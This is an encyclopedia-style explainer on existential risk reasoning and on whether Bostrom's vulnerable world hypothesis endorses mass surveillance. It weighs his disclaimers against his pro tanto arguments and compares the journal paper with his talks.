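# Existential risk reasoning and the charge that it justifies surveillance and authoritarian rule

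## What is existential risk reasoning, and what is it accused of?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently and drastically destroying humanity's potential for a good future. Existential risk reasoning uses the size of that possible loss to work out what people ought to do now. Researchers have studied the subject as its own field for a little over two decades, and much of what they recommend is uncontroversial, such as tracking asteroids, monitoring disease outbreaks and preventing accidental nuclear detonations. A smaller group of writings considers more drastic protections, such as constant surveillance of whole populations, police who intervene before a crime, or an authority able to overrule every state. Critics say that these writings favour authoritarian rule, lead to it, or give rulers an excuse for it. Defenders reply that the writers were working out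 what would follow if certain dangers were real.

### What counts as an existential risk

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted disasters by how many people they reach and how badly they harm each one. A car theft is a loss that one person can endure, while genocide destroys a people but leaves the rest of humanity alive. An existential disaster strikes everyone, and nobody recovers. The world wars do not meet this standard, and neither would a "Nazi-style Reich lasting for a decade", which Bostrom called extremely horrible but thought humanity could eventually recover from.

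Eleven years later, Bostrom (2013) refined the wording in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defining an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He divided such catastrophes into four classes based on "technological maturity", a state in which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest levels feasible. Humanity might die out before reaching that state, survive but never reach it (which he called permanent stagnation), reach it in a form so flawed that most of the possible value is lost for good, or reach it without such flaws but come to ruin afterwards.

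The word "desirable" brings a moral judgement into the definition, as Bostrom acknowledged, because calling a future dismally flawed requires some view of what a good one would contain. Much of the later dispute stems from this judgement. Bostrom's classification counts a billion years of peaceful and equal life without major technological progress as an existential catastrophe, like extinction by nuclear war, and many people who fear nuclear war would not accept that.

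Lasting tyranny also counts as an existential risk. The 2002 list includes a "repressive totalitarian global regime" and a misguided world government that uses surveillance or mind control to suppress revolt and halts progress for ever. Anyone who adopts Bostrom's definition therefore has reason to fear the strongest protective measures as well as to want them.

### Longtermism and very large stakes

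Existential risk reasoning often appears together with longtermism, but the two are separate. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, a volume by supporters and critics, describe longtermism roughly as the belief that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority today. This weak form allows for other priorities of equal weight. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, defend the stronger thesis that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future, meaning everything after some distant date, say a century from now. They state one version of the thesis about which options are best and another about what people ought to do. These can differ because an option can have the best results and still be wrong, for instance if it violates someone's rights.

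Strong longtermism also doesn't have to govern every choice. Greaves and Tarsney (2023) point out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard case for it concerns a small set of risks and decisions. Many critics worry about a broader form, in which the distant future determines the value of our options in nearly every decision. A person can also reject longtermism and still work on existential risk. If extinction is likely enough this century, saving the people alive today is reason enough to prevent it.

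Expected value links the two ideas. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a town can spend its budget on a clinic that will certainly save ten lives, or on a dam that lowers the chance of a flood by one in a thousand. The flood would kill a million people, so the dam saves a thousand lives in expectation and the clinic saves ten, even though the dam will almost certainly make no difference. The dam would still have the higher expected value if it lowered the chance by only one in fifty thousand, which would save twenty lives in expectation.

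Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent every future life, and nobody knows how many lives that would be. Uncertainty about the number can raise the expected total far more than it lowers it. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a 50% chance of there being no future people only halves the expected number, while a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years, instead of ten billion per century for one million years, multiplies it by a hundred. The expected total therefore depends mostly on the largest future a person takes at all seriously, and when that total is so large, a tiny reduction in extinction risk can outweigh a certain and substantial benefit today.

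Bostrom drew from this a rule he named maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He presented it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of concern for humanity as a whole, and denied that it is absolute because there are other moral ends. The arithmetic requires probabilities, but Bostrom granted that most of the risk in the coming century may lie in speculative scenarios whose probabilities no rigorous method can determine precisely. Another weakness is that a tiny chance of an enormous loss can dictate a decision, which philosophers call fanaticism. Greaves and MacAskill concede that a controversial assumption about very small probabilities may be essential to their case.

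In the example of the dam, nobody suffers from the protection itself. Suppose instead that preventing the flood required a camera in every home. If the loss of privacy is simply weighed against the harm prevented, a large enough disaster will outweigh it. Many moral theories instead treat rights as constraints, which make some acts wrong even when the results would be better. In *Staking Our Future*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen identifies the premise that would remove this obstacle. Under this premise, which he calls the Stakes Principle, such constraints become insignificant when enough value is at stake, and one ought simply to choose the best option. He argues that there are strong grounds to reject it.

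### Kinds of rule and kinds of surveillance

Authoritarian and totalitarian governments differ in how much of life they try to control, though people often use the two words as synonyms in political argument. An authoritarian government prevents free elections, independent courts and organised opposition from checking its power, but it leaves much of private life alone so long as people keep out of politics. Franco's Spain in its later decades is a common example. A totalitarian government, such as Stalin's, also tries to control work, family, belief and speech, usually in the name of an official ideology. Stable totalitarianism would be a totalitarian order that covered the whole world and lasted indefinitely, and this combination of global scope and permanence would make it an existential catastrophe.

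A measure can be authoritarian even if the government that adopts it is not. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The act allowed the authorities to detain migrants indefinitely without prosecuting them, but the country remained a democracy. Calling a proposed measure authoritarian is therefore a weaker claim than saying that its author wants a dictatorship.

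A similar distinction applies to surveillance. Targeted surveillance begins with a reason to watch a particular person, place or activity, as when a judge approves a wiretap on a suspect. Mass surveillance gathers information about a whole population without prior suspicion, then searches it for suspects. Some measures fall between the two. A rule requiring monitoring of every worker in a high-risk laboratory targets a dangerous activity, though nobody suspects the individual workers.

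Both kinds appear in the most disputed text in this debate. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers the possibility that some future invention will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger. Bostrom suggested targeted steps as partial protection, such as background checks for staff in some biological laboratories and having a small number of closely monitored companies make synthetic DNA for everyone else. He wrote that civilisation would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", the most complete form of mass surveillance, to have a general ability to cope with inventions that let almost anyone kill on a vast scale. An elected government could in principle run such a system under court supervision, so it is not the same as totalitarian rule, but it would give a totalitarian ruler much of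 the necessary machinery.

### The parties to the dispute

Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford until it closed in 2024, wrote the texts at the centre of the controversy. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised the field from within in *Democratising Risk* (2021). Cremer worked at Bostrom's institute and Kemp at its Cambridge counterpart, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Émile Torres, a philosopher who once supported longtermism, has become its best-known popular critic and regards it as a dangerous ideology. The economist Bryan Caplan counts a lasting world tyranny among the catastrophes to fear, and warns that a world government would make one more likely. Scholars of international security study securitisation, the process in which people in authority present an issue as a threat to survival, which makes exceptional measures seem legitimate.

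### Endorsing, implying and enabling

The accusation that existential risk reasoning "justifies" authoritarian rule can mean that an author recommends it, that the author's premises lead to it, or that powerful people could use the author's ideas to defend it. Proving one of these charges does not prove the others. All three appear in *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2024), the book-chapter version of an earlier paper. Cremer and Kemp write that Bostrom argues extreme surveillance is needed. They cite Torres and the philosopher Peter Singer for the worry that, on this view, almost any action is justified if people believe it improves the odds of survival. They also warn that others could easily co-opt the logic of protecting an immensely valuable future, but add that most people who accept that logic have no wish to justify abhorrent acts.

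Whether an author endorses a measure has to be judged from the text. The best evidence is a passage in which the author recommends the measure in their own voice after weighing the objections. Most of the disputed passages fall short of that, to varying degrees. An author may only describe a measure, or may offer a pro tanto reason for it, meaning a reason that counts in its favour but can be outweighed. An author may also recommend a measure on a condition, and then it matters a great deal how likely the author thinks the condition is. Bostrom wrote in 2019 that protection against civilisational disaster is a "considerable reason in favor" of comprehensive surveillance and global governance, but also that his paper offered "no judgment" on the overall balance. Such a disclaimer is evidence that the author does not endorse the measure, but a firm recommendation elsewhere in the same work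 would weaken it.

Some of his earlier statements were less guarded. In 2002 Bostrom named surveillance among several technologies for which he saw a strong initial case for development "as vigorously as possible", because it could make necessary regulation easier to enforce. In a note, he conceded that dictators could use it too, and recommended "two-way transparency", an idea of the writer David Brin in which citizens can also watch the agencies that watch them. Bostrom's support for the technology did not depend on a hypothetical disaster coming true, but it was not support for authoritarian rule, since authoritarian governments do not let citizens inspect the police.

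The charge of implication concerns logic, so it can succeed even if the author rejects the conclusion and has never written a sentence in favour of surveillance. A critic has to state the premises, show that the author accepts them, and show that the conclusion follows. The argument for mass surveillance needs five premises, more than critics usually list. Averting the catastrophe must outweigh almost everything else. Surveillance must lower the risk, and no gentler measure can do nearly as well. It must not create an equal danger of its own, such as a permanent tyranny. There must also be no right or constraint that forbids it regardless of the stakes. Strong longtermism about value supplies at most the first of these premises. A defender needs to show only that one of them is false or that the author never accepted it.

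Whether existential risk reasoning enables authoritarian rule is a question of cause and effect. A government can selectively quote even an argument that is valid, humane and carefully qualified. Cremer and Kemp draw a comparison with Marx, who they think never meant communism to justify brutal dictatorships, though Stalin and others used it that way. The strongest evidence would be a case where an official used existential risk to defend a coercive measure, and there was some reason to think the measure would have failed without that argument. Historical parallels are weaker evidence, because governments have long managed to expand their powers by pointing to war, crime and terrorism. Evidence that these ideas have reached people in power is weaker still. Cremer and Kemp note that a report by the UN Secretary-General refers to existential risks, and that Boris Johnson, as British prime minister,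 referred to the existential risk scholar Toby Ord. These references show that people in power have heard of the ideas, which is necessary for using them either well or badly.

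## What does the vulnerable world hypothesis argue?

In his 2019 paper, Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from a giant urn, with no way to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and the rest have been shades of grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom put down to luck rather than careful policy. Earlier writers had worried about such inventions, but Nielsen wrote in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that he knew of no earlier in-depth analysis.

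Bostrom did not set out his argument as a list, but it has roughly these steps:

1. If technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the present world order changes a great deal. This is the vulnerable world hypothesis.
2. Civilisation could protect itself in four ways: by restricting technological development, by changing people's motives, by policing so effective that it stops almost every seriously prohibited act in advance, or by global governance strong enough to make states cooperate.
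3. Restricting technology and changing motives would give only limited protection. So would secrecy, control of materials, deterrence and greater caution.
4. Policing alone could deal with some of the possible dangers and global governance alone with others, but some would need both.
5. A danger may become visible too late for anyone to build these powers in response.
6. Therefore there is a pro tanto reason to develop much stronger preventive policing and global governance, possibly before any particular danger appears.

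After a TED talk in April 2019, Bostrom told Oxford's student newspaper that a "general capacity to stabilize civilization" against black balls would require extremely effective preventive policing, "supported by mass surveillance", and ways to solve the worst global coordination problems (Cherwell, *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*).

Bostrom claimed that only the two strong powers together would give general protection, meaning protection against most of the range of dangerous inventions, including those nobody has thought of. Narrower measures could guard against particular inventions. His claim could be true even if the urn holds no black ball, just as lifeboats may be the only protection against sinking on a ship that never sinks. How much the claim matters in practice depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true, since Bostrom took the strength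 of the reason in step 6 to be roughly proportional to that probability. He regarded the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thought it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later research showed that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Nielsen calculates that the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices.

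The imaginary Szilard sees that he must keep his discovery secret. But his colleagues will go on publishing unless he explains the danger, and explaining it spreads the knowledge further. Even if he and Albert Einstein persuaded President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories, physicists who had lost their field would speculate about the reason, and some would work it out. Government employees would let details slip, spies would carry them abroad, and foreign scientists would make the discovery on their own.

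The government could try to remove the ingredients instead. But it could not do without metal, and even if it confiscated every window pane, pieces of glass would remain across the country for years. Meanwhile extortionists, nihilists and people who merely wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. Bostrom expected survivors to live without glass or electricity, under a regime of paid informants, police raids on homes, continuous digital monitoring and on-the-spot execution for possessing banned materials. He called this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, order collapses and factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can make another bomb. If civilisation recovered, people would remember the method or rediscover it.

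The real world avoided this history because of a fact of physics that nobody knew in advance. Even experts can guess wrongly about such facts. Nielsen cites Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the American armed forces during the Second World War, who had taught physics and chemistry. Leahy predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off, saying he spoke "as an expert in explosives".

### What the hypothesis says

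In Bostrom's wording of step 1, devastation becomes "extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is his name for today's world order, and he defined it by three features.

States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to carry out an illegal act, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Capacity for global governance is also limited, because states have no reliable way to solve coordination problems between them when their vital security interests are at stake. Finally, people and states have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and some, called the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if doing so would harm them severely.

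Scholars of international relations often use "anarchy" to mean the absence of a government above states. Bostrom's term also covers states' incomplete control over the people within them. Even well-run states fail to prevent some murders. Societies can tolerate a small failure rate while one person can kill only a few others, but not if one person can destroy a city.

"Devastation" here means any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for over a decade. In 2019, 15 per cent of the population was more than a billion people. That share is more than twice the proportion killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic combined. World GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression, and mostly recovered within a few years.

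Such an event would be terrible but would fall well short of extinction, so the argument does not depend on longtermism. Bostrom mentioned a stricter version of the hypothesis that concerns existential catastrophe, but he chose the lower threshold because he was asking what would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic change. He thought that even people who distrust government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

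### Four kinds of vulnerability

Easy nukes are an example of Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly cause devastation. The more destructive a technology is, the less easy it has to be to qualify, and vice versa. If five semi-skilled people could make one small, bulky nuclear bomb after a year's work, most cities would probably survive, so the technology might not qualify. If the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, the technology would qualify, because only one group in the world would have to succeed.

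In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive an attack and retaliate, partly because an enemy could not find all their submarines. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches were very hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would then have escaped largely unharmed, so each would have had reason to attack out of fear of the other.

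In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each do a little damage for ordinary reasons, and it adds up to a disaster. In the hypothetical scenario "worse global warming", the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is, so temperatures rise by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about three. No individual driver or electricity user intends this outcome or could cause it alone.

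The remaining category, Type 0, covers accidents. A technology carries a hidden risk, and responsible people go ahead because they believe the benefits outweigh the harms. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly starts converting ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Physicists consider the chance negligible, but their calculations could contain an error. In 1954, the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted six because American scientists had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute to the reaction.

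These categories call for different remedies:

| Type | Example | Who causes the harm | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | A few individuals or small groups with destructive motives | Preventive policing, plus global governance if some states refuse to police |
| 2a | Safe first strike | A few powerful states acting on strong incentives | Global governance |
| 2b | Worse global warming | Very many people acting on ordinary incentives | Global governance and ordinary enforcement; intensive policing in some cases |
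| 0 | Strange matter accident | Well-meaning people who misjudge a risk | Greater caution, if others who could use the technology are careful too |

Some dangers, such as a deadly pathogen that anyone could make, would require both powers. Each state would have to stop its residents from releasing the pathogen, and one state without effective controls would put everyone else at risk. Bostrom wrote that it would be unacceptable for even a single state to fail to set up continuous surveillance or some other almost perfectly reliable safeguard.

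Surveillance would do little about a safe first strike, because the danger comes from states. Bostrom thought that stronger domestic control might make war more likely, since modern states used their power to tax, conscript and spread propaganda in the bloodiest wars in history. Worse global warming would not require intensive surveillance, because emissions build up slowly. Governments could penalise polluters afterwards, and it would not matter if a few escaped. Bostrom described other Type-2b dangers that might require it, such as an invention that makes organised crime much easier to expand.

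Neither policing nor global governance directly solves the Type-0 problem because, by definition, the people in charge would go ahead with the technology even if they were well coordinated. Bostrom allows for this, writing that the two powers together would be enough to stabilise "most vulnerabilities".

### Why the other remedies fall short

The case for policing and global governance depends on ruling out the alternatives. The most obvious alternative is to stop inventing things. Bostrom used "technology" broadly enough to include scientific ideas, ideologies and ways of organising people, so a complete halt would mean ending almost all invention everywhere. He considered this unrealistic, and a successful halt would be the permanent stagnation that he counted as an existential catastrophe.

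Bostrom thought a selective approach was more promising. Under what he calls differential technological development, people slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. For instance, they would avoid research into enriching uranium with lasers, because it could make bomb material easier to produce, and put more effort into monitoring disease outbreaks. The order in which inventions arrive can matter even if all of them will arrive eventually. However, a head start doesn't help for long if the defence is far harder to develop than the weapon, or if attackers have the advantage even when both technologies are mature.

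Another possibility is to change what people want. For Type-1 dangers, Bostrom argued that this would achieve little unless it left almost nobody with destructive motives. He estimated that halving the number of people with such motives, whom he called the "apocalyptic residual", might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because the number of attackers a future technology would require is unknown and could range over several orders of magnitude.

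To illustrate the estimate with invented numbers, suppose that the residual contains 10,000 people and that the number needed to devastate civilisation lies somewhere between 1 and 10,000. Suppose also that the probability is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that the number needed is as likely to fall between 1 and 10 as between 1,000 and 10,000. If the residual shrinks to 5,000, civilisation is saved only if the number needed is above 5,000. The chance of that is log₁₀(2) ÷ 4, or about 7.5 per cent.

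Persuasion is more likely to work when only a few states hold the dangerous technology. The possibility of a safe first strike would be much less alarming between countries that trusted each other as Finland and Sweden do. Temptation makes Type-2b dangers harder to prevent by persuasion. Bostrom imagined an action that saves each person a small share of their annual income but devastates civilisation if half the world takes it. He guessed that a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt half the population. If people became twice as altruistic, so that tempting half of them took a saving of 2 per cent instead of 1, this would avert disaster only where the saving lay between those two figures.

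Secrecy fails because others can rediscover a secret, and because keeping it requires everyone who knows it to stay silent. If 100 scientists each have an independent 5 per cent chance of publishing, the chance that at least one will publish is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. Governments can restrict access to rare materials such as enriched uranium, but not to ingredients as common as glass and batteries. Deterrence works on people who fear punishment, but some members of the apocalyptic residual would act even if they were certain to be caught. Caution by one laboratory or country does not restrain others that acquire the technology later.

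### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom concluded that states facing a Type-1 danger would have to watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction. He thought it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and cannot be deterred by any threat. In a world of 7.7 billion people, that would be more than 7,700 potential attackers.

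To show what very intensive surveillance could look like, Bostrom imagined a society he called the High-tech Panopticon, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a hidden guard could watch any inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI programs classify what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues.

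If a program detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a large office complex staffed day and night. A "freedom officer" watches and listens, then decides what to do. The officer can use the tag to ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, and can also send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Wearers who persist in a banned activity after repeated warnings may face arrest or another penalty. People may take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles.

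The sketch has some safeguards. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them, while other software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. In a note, Bostrom suggested that a random group of 100 citizens could review an anonymous version of a suspicious feed, and the authorities would see the full version only if at least ten voted to investigate. He also mentioned a partial system in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" would wear tags. He chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the full range of ways a government could use the system.

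Bostrom described two ways such a system might come about. Societies could drift into it as monitoring became cheaper and more convenient, through consumer applications, targeted advertising and efforts to stop crimes such as child abuse. Or a disaster could frighten states into a crash programme. In *How vulnerable is the world?*, a popular version of the argument, Bostrom and van der Merwe suggest that resistance to the tags might subside after attacks had destroyed a few major cities. The 2019 paper also discusses how states without a complete monitoring system might try locking people up in advance on weak evidence.

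### What the system would cost

Bostrom wrote that if the cost of monitoring one person for a year fell to around US$140, governments could monitor the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He gave no breakdown of this hypothetical price. He also did not say how he was measuring GDP, and in 2019 the claim was true on only one of the two common measures.

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2019* (2019) put the population at 7.7 billion, so the system would have cost about $1.08 trillion a year. According to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), world output in 2019 was $88.5 trillion at market exchange rates and $140.6 trillion at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. The system would therefore have cost about 1.2 per cent of output at market rates and about 0.8 per cent at purchasing power parity. To stay below 1 per cent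 at market rates, it would have had to cost less than about $115 a person each year.

By 2026 the claim holds on both measures. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which uses United Nations projections, gives a population of 8.3 billion, and the IMF projects world output of $126.3 trillion at market rates and $222.8 trillion at purchasing power parity. At $140 a person, the total cost is about $1.16 trillion, or roughly 0.9 per cent of output at market rates and 0.5 per cent at purchasing power parity. Part of this improvement comes from inflation, which raises the dollar value of world output while the price in the example stays at $140.

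Bostrom thought the system might even save money at this price. If it worked as intended, it could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime, and governments would then spend less on police, courts and prisons.

### Building it before the danger appears

Bostrom doubted that there would be enough time to act if the world waited until a specific black ball was in sight. During the Cold War both superpowers knew that a nuclear war could destroy them, and they could have greatly reduced the danger by dismantling most of their weapons, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. International agreements are slow because governments have to negotiate the terms, overcome opposition at home and set up institutions, and some may change their minds along the way.

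A surveillance system would also take years to build and make reliable, while a new danger could emerge within days. Bostrom imagined a leading laboratory publishing a paper in *Science*, and a blogger looking for readers then explaining how anyone could use the result to cause mass destruction. The time left to respond might be "as short as hours or days", or even negative, meaning that protection would have to be in place before the danger was clear to everyone. This might happen if people could plausibly deny the threat, or if officials could not explain it without teaching others how to carry it out.

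As a compromise, Bostrom suggested that states could build the capacity for intrusive surveillance and rapid interception in advance, then keep it on standby, well short of full use. He acknowledged that a standby system has its own dangers. Governments would have built the machinery for "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later ruler might use.

Bostrom proposed to reduce this danger through "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to consent before the system could operate, and each decision-maker would receive only the information they legitimately needed. He thought there might be no fundamental barrier to a system that was both effective and somewhat resistant to abuse, but left open how likely such a system was in practice.

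Bostrom also questioned whether building early would increase the risk of totalitarianism. A careful project begun in calm times might keep a government from rushing through a more dangerous one during a crisis. Even if the risk did rise on balance, he wrote, it might be worth accepting for general protection against Type-1 threats.

### Partial measures

Bostrom suggested that it might be prudent to begin with the fields where black balls seem most likely to appear, and his main example is biotechnology. He proposed background checks for some laboratory staff, close monitoring of companies that make DNA, better tracking of important materials and equipment, stricter rules requiring suppliers to verify their customers, and better ways for whistleblowers to report abuse. Funding bodies and ethics committees could consider whether a project's results would reduce the skill that a bioterrorist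 needs. Funders could also favour work that is mainly protective, such as monitoring outbreaks and improving air filters.

Bostrom and van der Merwe add that governments could require licences to prevent amateur genetic engineering. They also propose giving the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, more money and powers to verify that states comply.

None of these steps requires everyone to wear a camera around their neck. But Bostrom warned that they would cover only some of the possible dangers and might work only for a time. He advised anyone who could influence policing or global governance as a whole to consider that fundamental changes there "may be the only way" to protect against such dangers in general.

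## Does the vulnerable world paper endorse ubiquitous surveillance?

Bostrom argued that there is a real reason to build a system that monitors everyone, but he did not conclude that anyone should build it. He ended his paper by advising people with influence over policing or global governance to consider that fundamental changes in those areas may be the only way to get general protection. Two pages earlier, he had written that he offered "no judgment" on the overall balance of arguments about such changes. Critics tend to quote the advice and defenders the disclaimer, both accurately.

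### Where Bostrom withheld judgement

Bostrom included disclaimers throughout the paper. In the introduction, he wrote that his points "by no means settle questions about the desirability" of mass surveillance or stronger global governance. He also left open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and said that its consequences needed further analysis before they could deliver "any definitive policy implications". In the conclusion, he repeated that he had not settled whether the changes would be desirable "all-things-considered", meaning after weighing every relevant argument.

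Before discussing policing, Bostrom wrote that he would say "almost nothing about the potential downsides", partly because most people already knew them, and he warned readers not to infer that the objections were weak. He later spent a paragraph on possible harms. For example, despots could use surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, and people who knew that everything they said was on record might become guarded and conventional. The next paragraph lists possible benefits, such as less crime and milder punishments.

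Bostrom also wrote that the argument supports only the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, along with whatever helps to create that ability. A government could not cite it as a reason to monitor an opposition party. But the government could still use the same equipment to do so, since a camera worn around someone's neck records a political meeting as easily as the assembly of a bomb.

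### Where he argued in favour

In a box headed "Policy Implications" on the first page, Bostrom wrote that civilisation "would need" real-time worldwide surveillance to have a general capacity to deal with inventions that put mass destruction within anyone's reach. He added that in some scenarios the system would have to exist before the invention. As worded, this is a claim about what a goal requires, and it doesn't recommend pursuing that goal. Still, the heading makes it easy to read the claim as advice, and is hard to square with his remark that definitive policy implications would have to wait.

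Bostrom used plainer language when he wanted to recommend something. In the same box, he wrote that "we should use times of relative peace" to build better ways of resolving international disputes. Elsewhere he told researchers "don't work on bioweapons". He never wrote, without attaching a condition, that states should put everyone under surveillance.

Bostrom came closest to endorsing ubiquitous surveillance in a passage about a hypothetical biological weapon that one person could use to kill billions. He wrote that a state that refused to set up continuous surveillance, or some equally reliable safeguard, would be "a delinquent member of the international community". He suggested that it might refuse because it "values personal freedom too highly". The words "too highly" express his own severe judgement, but it applies only in a world where such a weapon exists, and he allowed for safeguards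 other than surveillance.

Bostrom's most important statement is that general protection is a "considerable reason in favor" of comprehensive surveillance and global governance. That statement doesn't depend on any such weapon. The reason gets stronger with the probability of the hypothesis, which Bostrom thought nobody should confidently reject. If confidently rejecting it means being at least 90 per cent sure it is false, a reasonable person gives it more than a 10 per cent chance, and so already has some reason to favour surveillance. Bostrom wrote that once people take this reason into account, their view of policies that strengthen these powers should "become more favourable than it otherwise would have been".

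### How a reason can fall short of a conclusion

Suppose Maria may soon get a job across the city, and a flat next to the office is for rent. The possible job gives her a reason to take the flat now, because it may be gone by the time the firm decides. The reason is stronger if the offer is more likely, but she has it even before an offer arrives. It is a pro tanto reason, which means a high rent or a damp bedroom could outweigh it, but the short commute would still count in the flat's favour. If a friend explains this to her and admits that he hasn't looked at the rent, he has argued for taking the flat without concluding that she should take it.

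Bostrom's argument has the same structure, with the vulnerable world in place of the job and the surveillance system in place of the flat. The risk of losing the flat corresponds to his worry that there might be too little warning of a black ball to build the system in time.

Bostrom gave no figure for the probability that the hypothesis is true or for the harm surveillance would do, so a reader could accept his whole argument and still reject surveillance. Suppose, for illustration, that surveillance would bring 100 units of benefit if the hypothesis is true, and 20 units of harm whether it is true or not. If the hypothesis has a 10 per cent chance of being true, the expected benefit is 10 units, which is less than the harm. At 30 per cent it is 30 units, which is more. On these numbers, surveillance is worthwhile only if the chance is above 20 per cent.

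A paper's emphasis can also suggest which way its author leans. Bostrom came closest to showing a leaning towards surveillance when he discussed the risk that a well-intentioned surveillance project would make totalitarianism more likely. He wrote that it "might be worth accepting that risk" to gain general protection against inventions that let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction. Taken literally, "might" only keeps the possibility open, but he was answering an objection, and he did not add that the risk might equally not be worth accepting. The remark suggests some sympathy for the trade-off, although he never compared the likelihood of a lasting tyranny with that of the disasters surveillance was supposed to prevent.

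### The popular versions

Bostrom also presented the argument in interviews and in a magazine article. These versions keep some of his qualifications and lose others.

| | Journal paper (2019) | TED conversation (2019) | Aeon article (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the hypothesis true? | An open question | "Hard to say", though there may well be black balls | An open question |
| Overall verdict on surveillance | None | None, with a warning of "massive risks" | None |
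| Strength of the reason for it | "Considerable", and proportional to the probability of the hypothesis | No statement | No statement |
| Added risk of totalitarianism | Might be worth accepting | No mention | A real risk, with no view on whether to accept it |
| Smaller measures | Several, mainly in biotechnology | Central services for making DNA | Several, mainly in biotechnology |

In April 2019, seven months before the journal published the paper, Bostrom explained the hypothesis on stage to Chris Anderson, the head of TED. TED's page for the conversation, *How civilization could destroy itself* (2019), shows almost 2.6 million views. The full title adds "and 4 ways we could prevent it", but Bostrom said that a general halt to technology was neither feasible nor desirable, and that changing people's motives had only limited potential. That left preventive policing and global governance.

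Bostrom's talk *How civilization could destroy itself*, transcribed on the subtitling site Amara, is lighter in tone than the paper. He asked the audience to imagine a necklace with cameras that everyone had to wear, and joked that "to make it go down better" one could call it a freedom tag. He had chosen the Orwellian name as a warning in the paper, but on stage he used it as a joke about marketing, and the audience laughed. He said straight afterwards that the idea carried huge problems and risks, and he later returned to the point without prompting. He said he was "just pointing out" that policing and global governance might turn out to be the only ways to survive a black ball. Anderson never asked what the risks were, so the audience didn't learn what they might be.

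Bostrom was more definite about biotechnology. When Anderson proposed strict international rules on where synthetic biology takes place, he replied "I totally agree". He suggested that four or five centres around the world could make DNA to order, so that individual laboratories would not need their own machines. But he disagreed when Anderson said that pushing ahead with technology at full speed was no longer an option. Bostrom called it a tempting option that "might work", though it would leave civilisation vulnerable. This suggests he did not think universal surveillance was already necessary.

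A month earlier, Bostrom had discussed the hypothesis with the podcaster Sam Harris. The list of topics for Harris's *Will We Destroy the Future?* (2019) includes "the possible need for 'turnkey totalitarianism'". In the paper, Bostrom used that phrase for the danger of keeping a surveillance system on standby, whereas Harris's list uses it for something the world may need. Bostrom did think that some dangers would require a system in advance, so the words "possible need" are consistent with his view, but readers couldn't tell from the list that he had used the phrase for a danger of the system itself.

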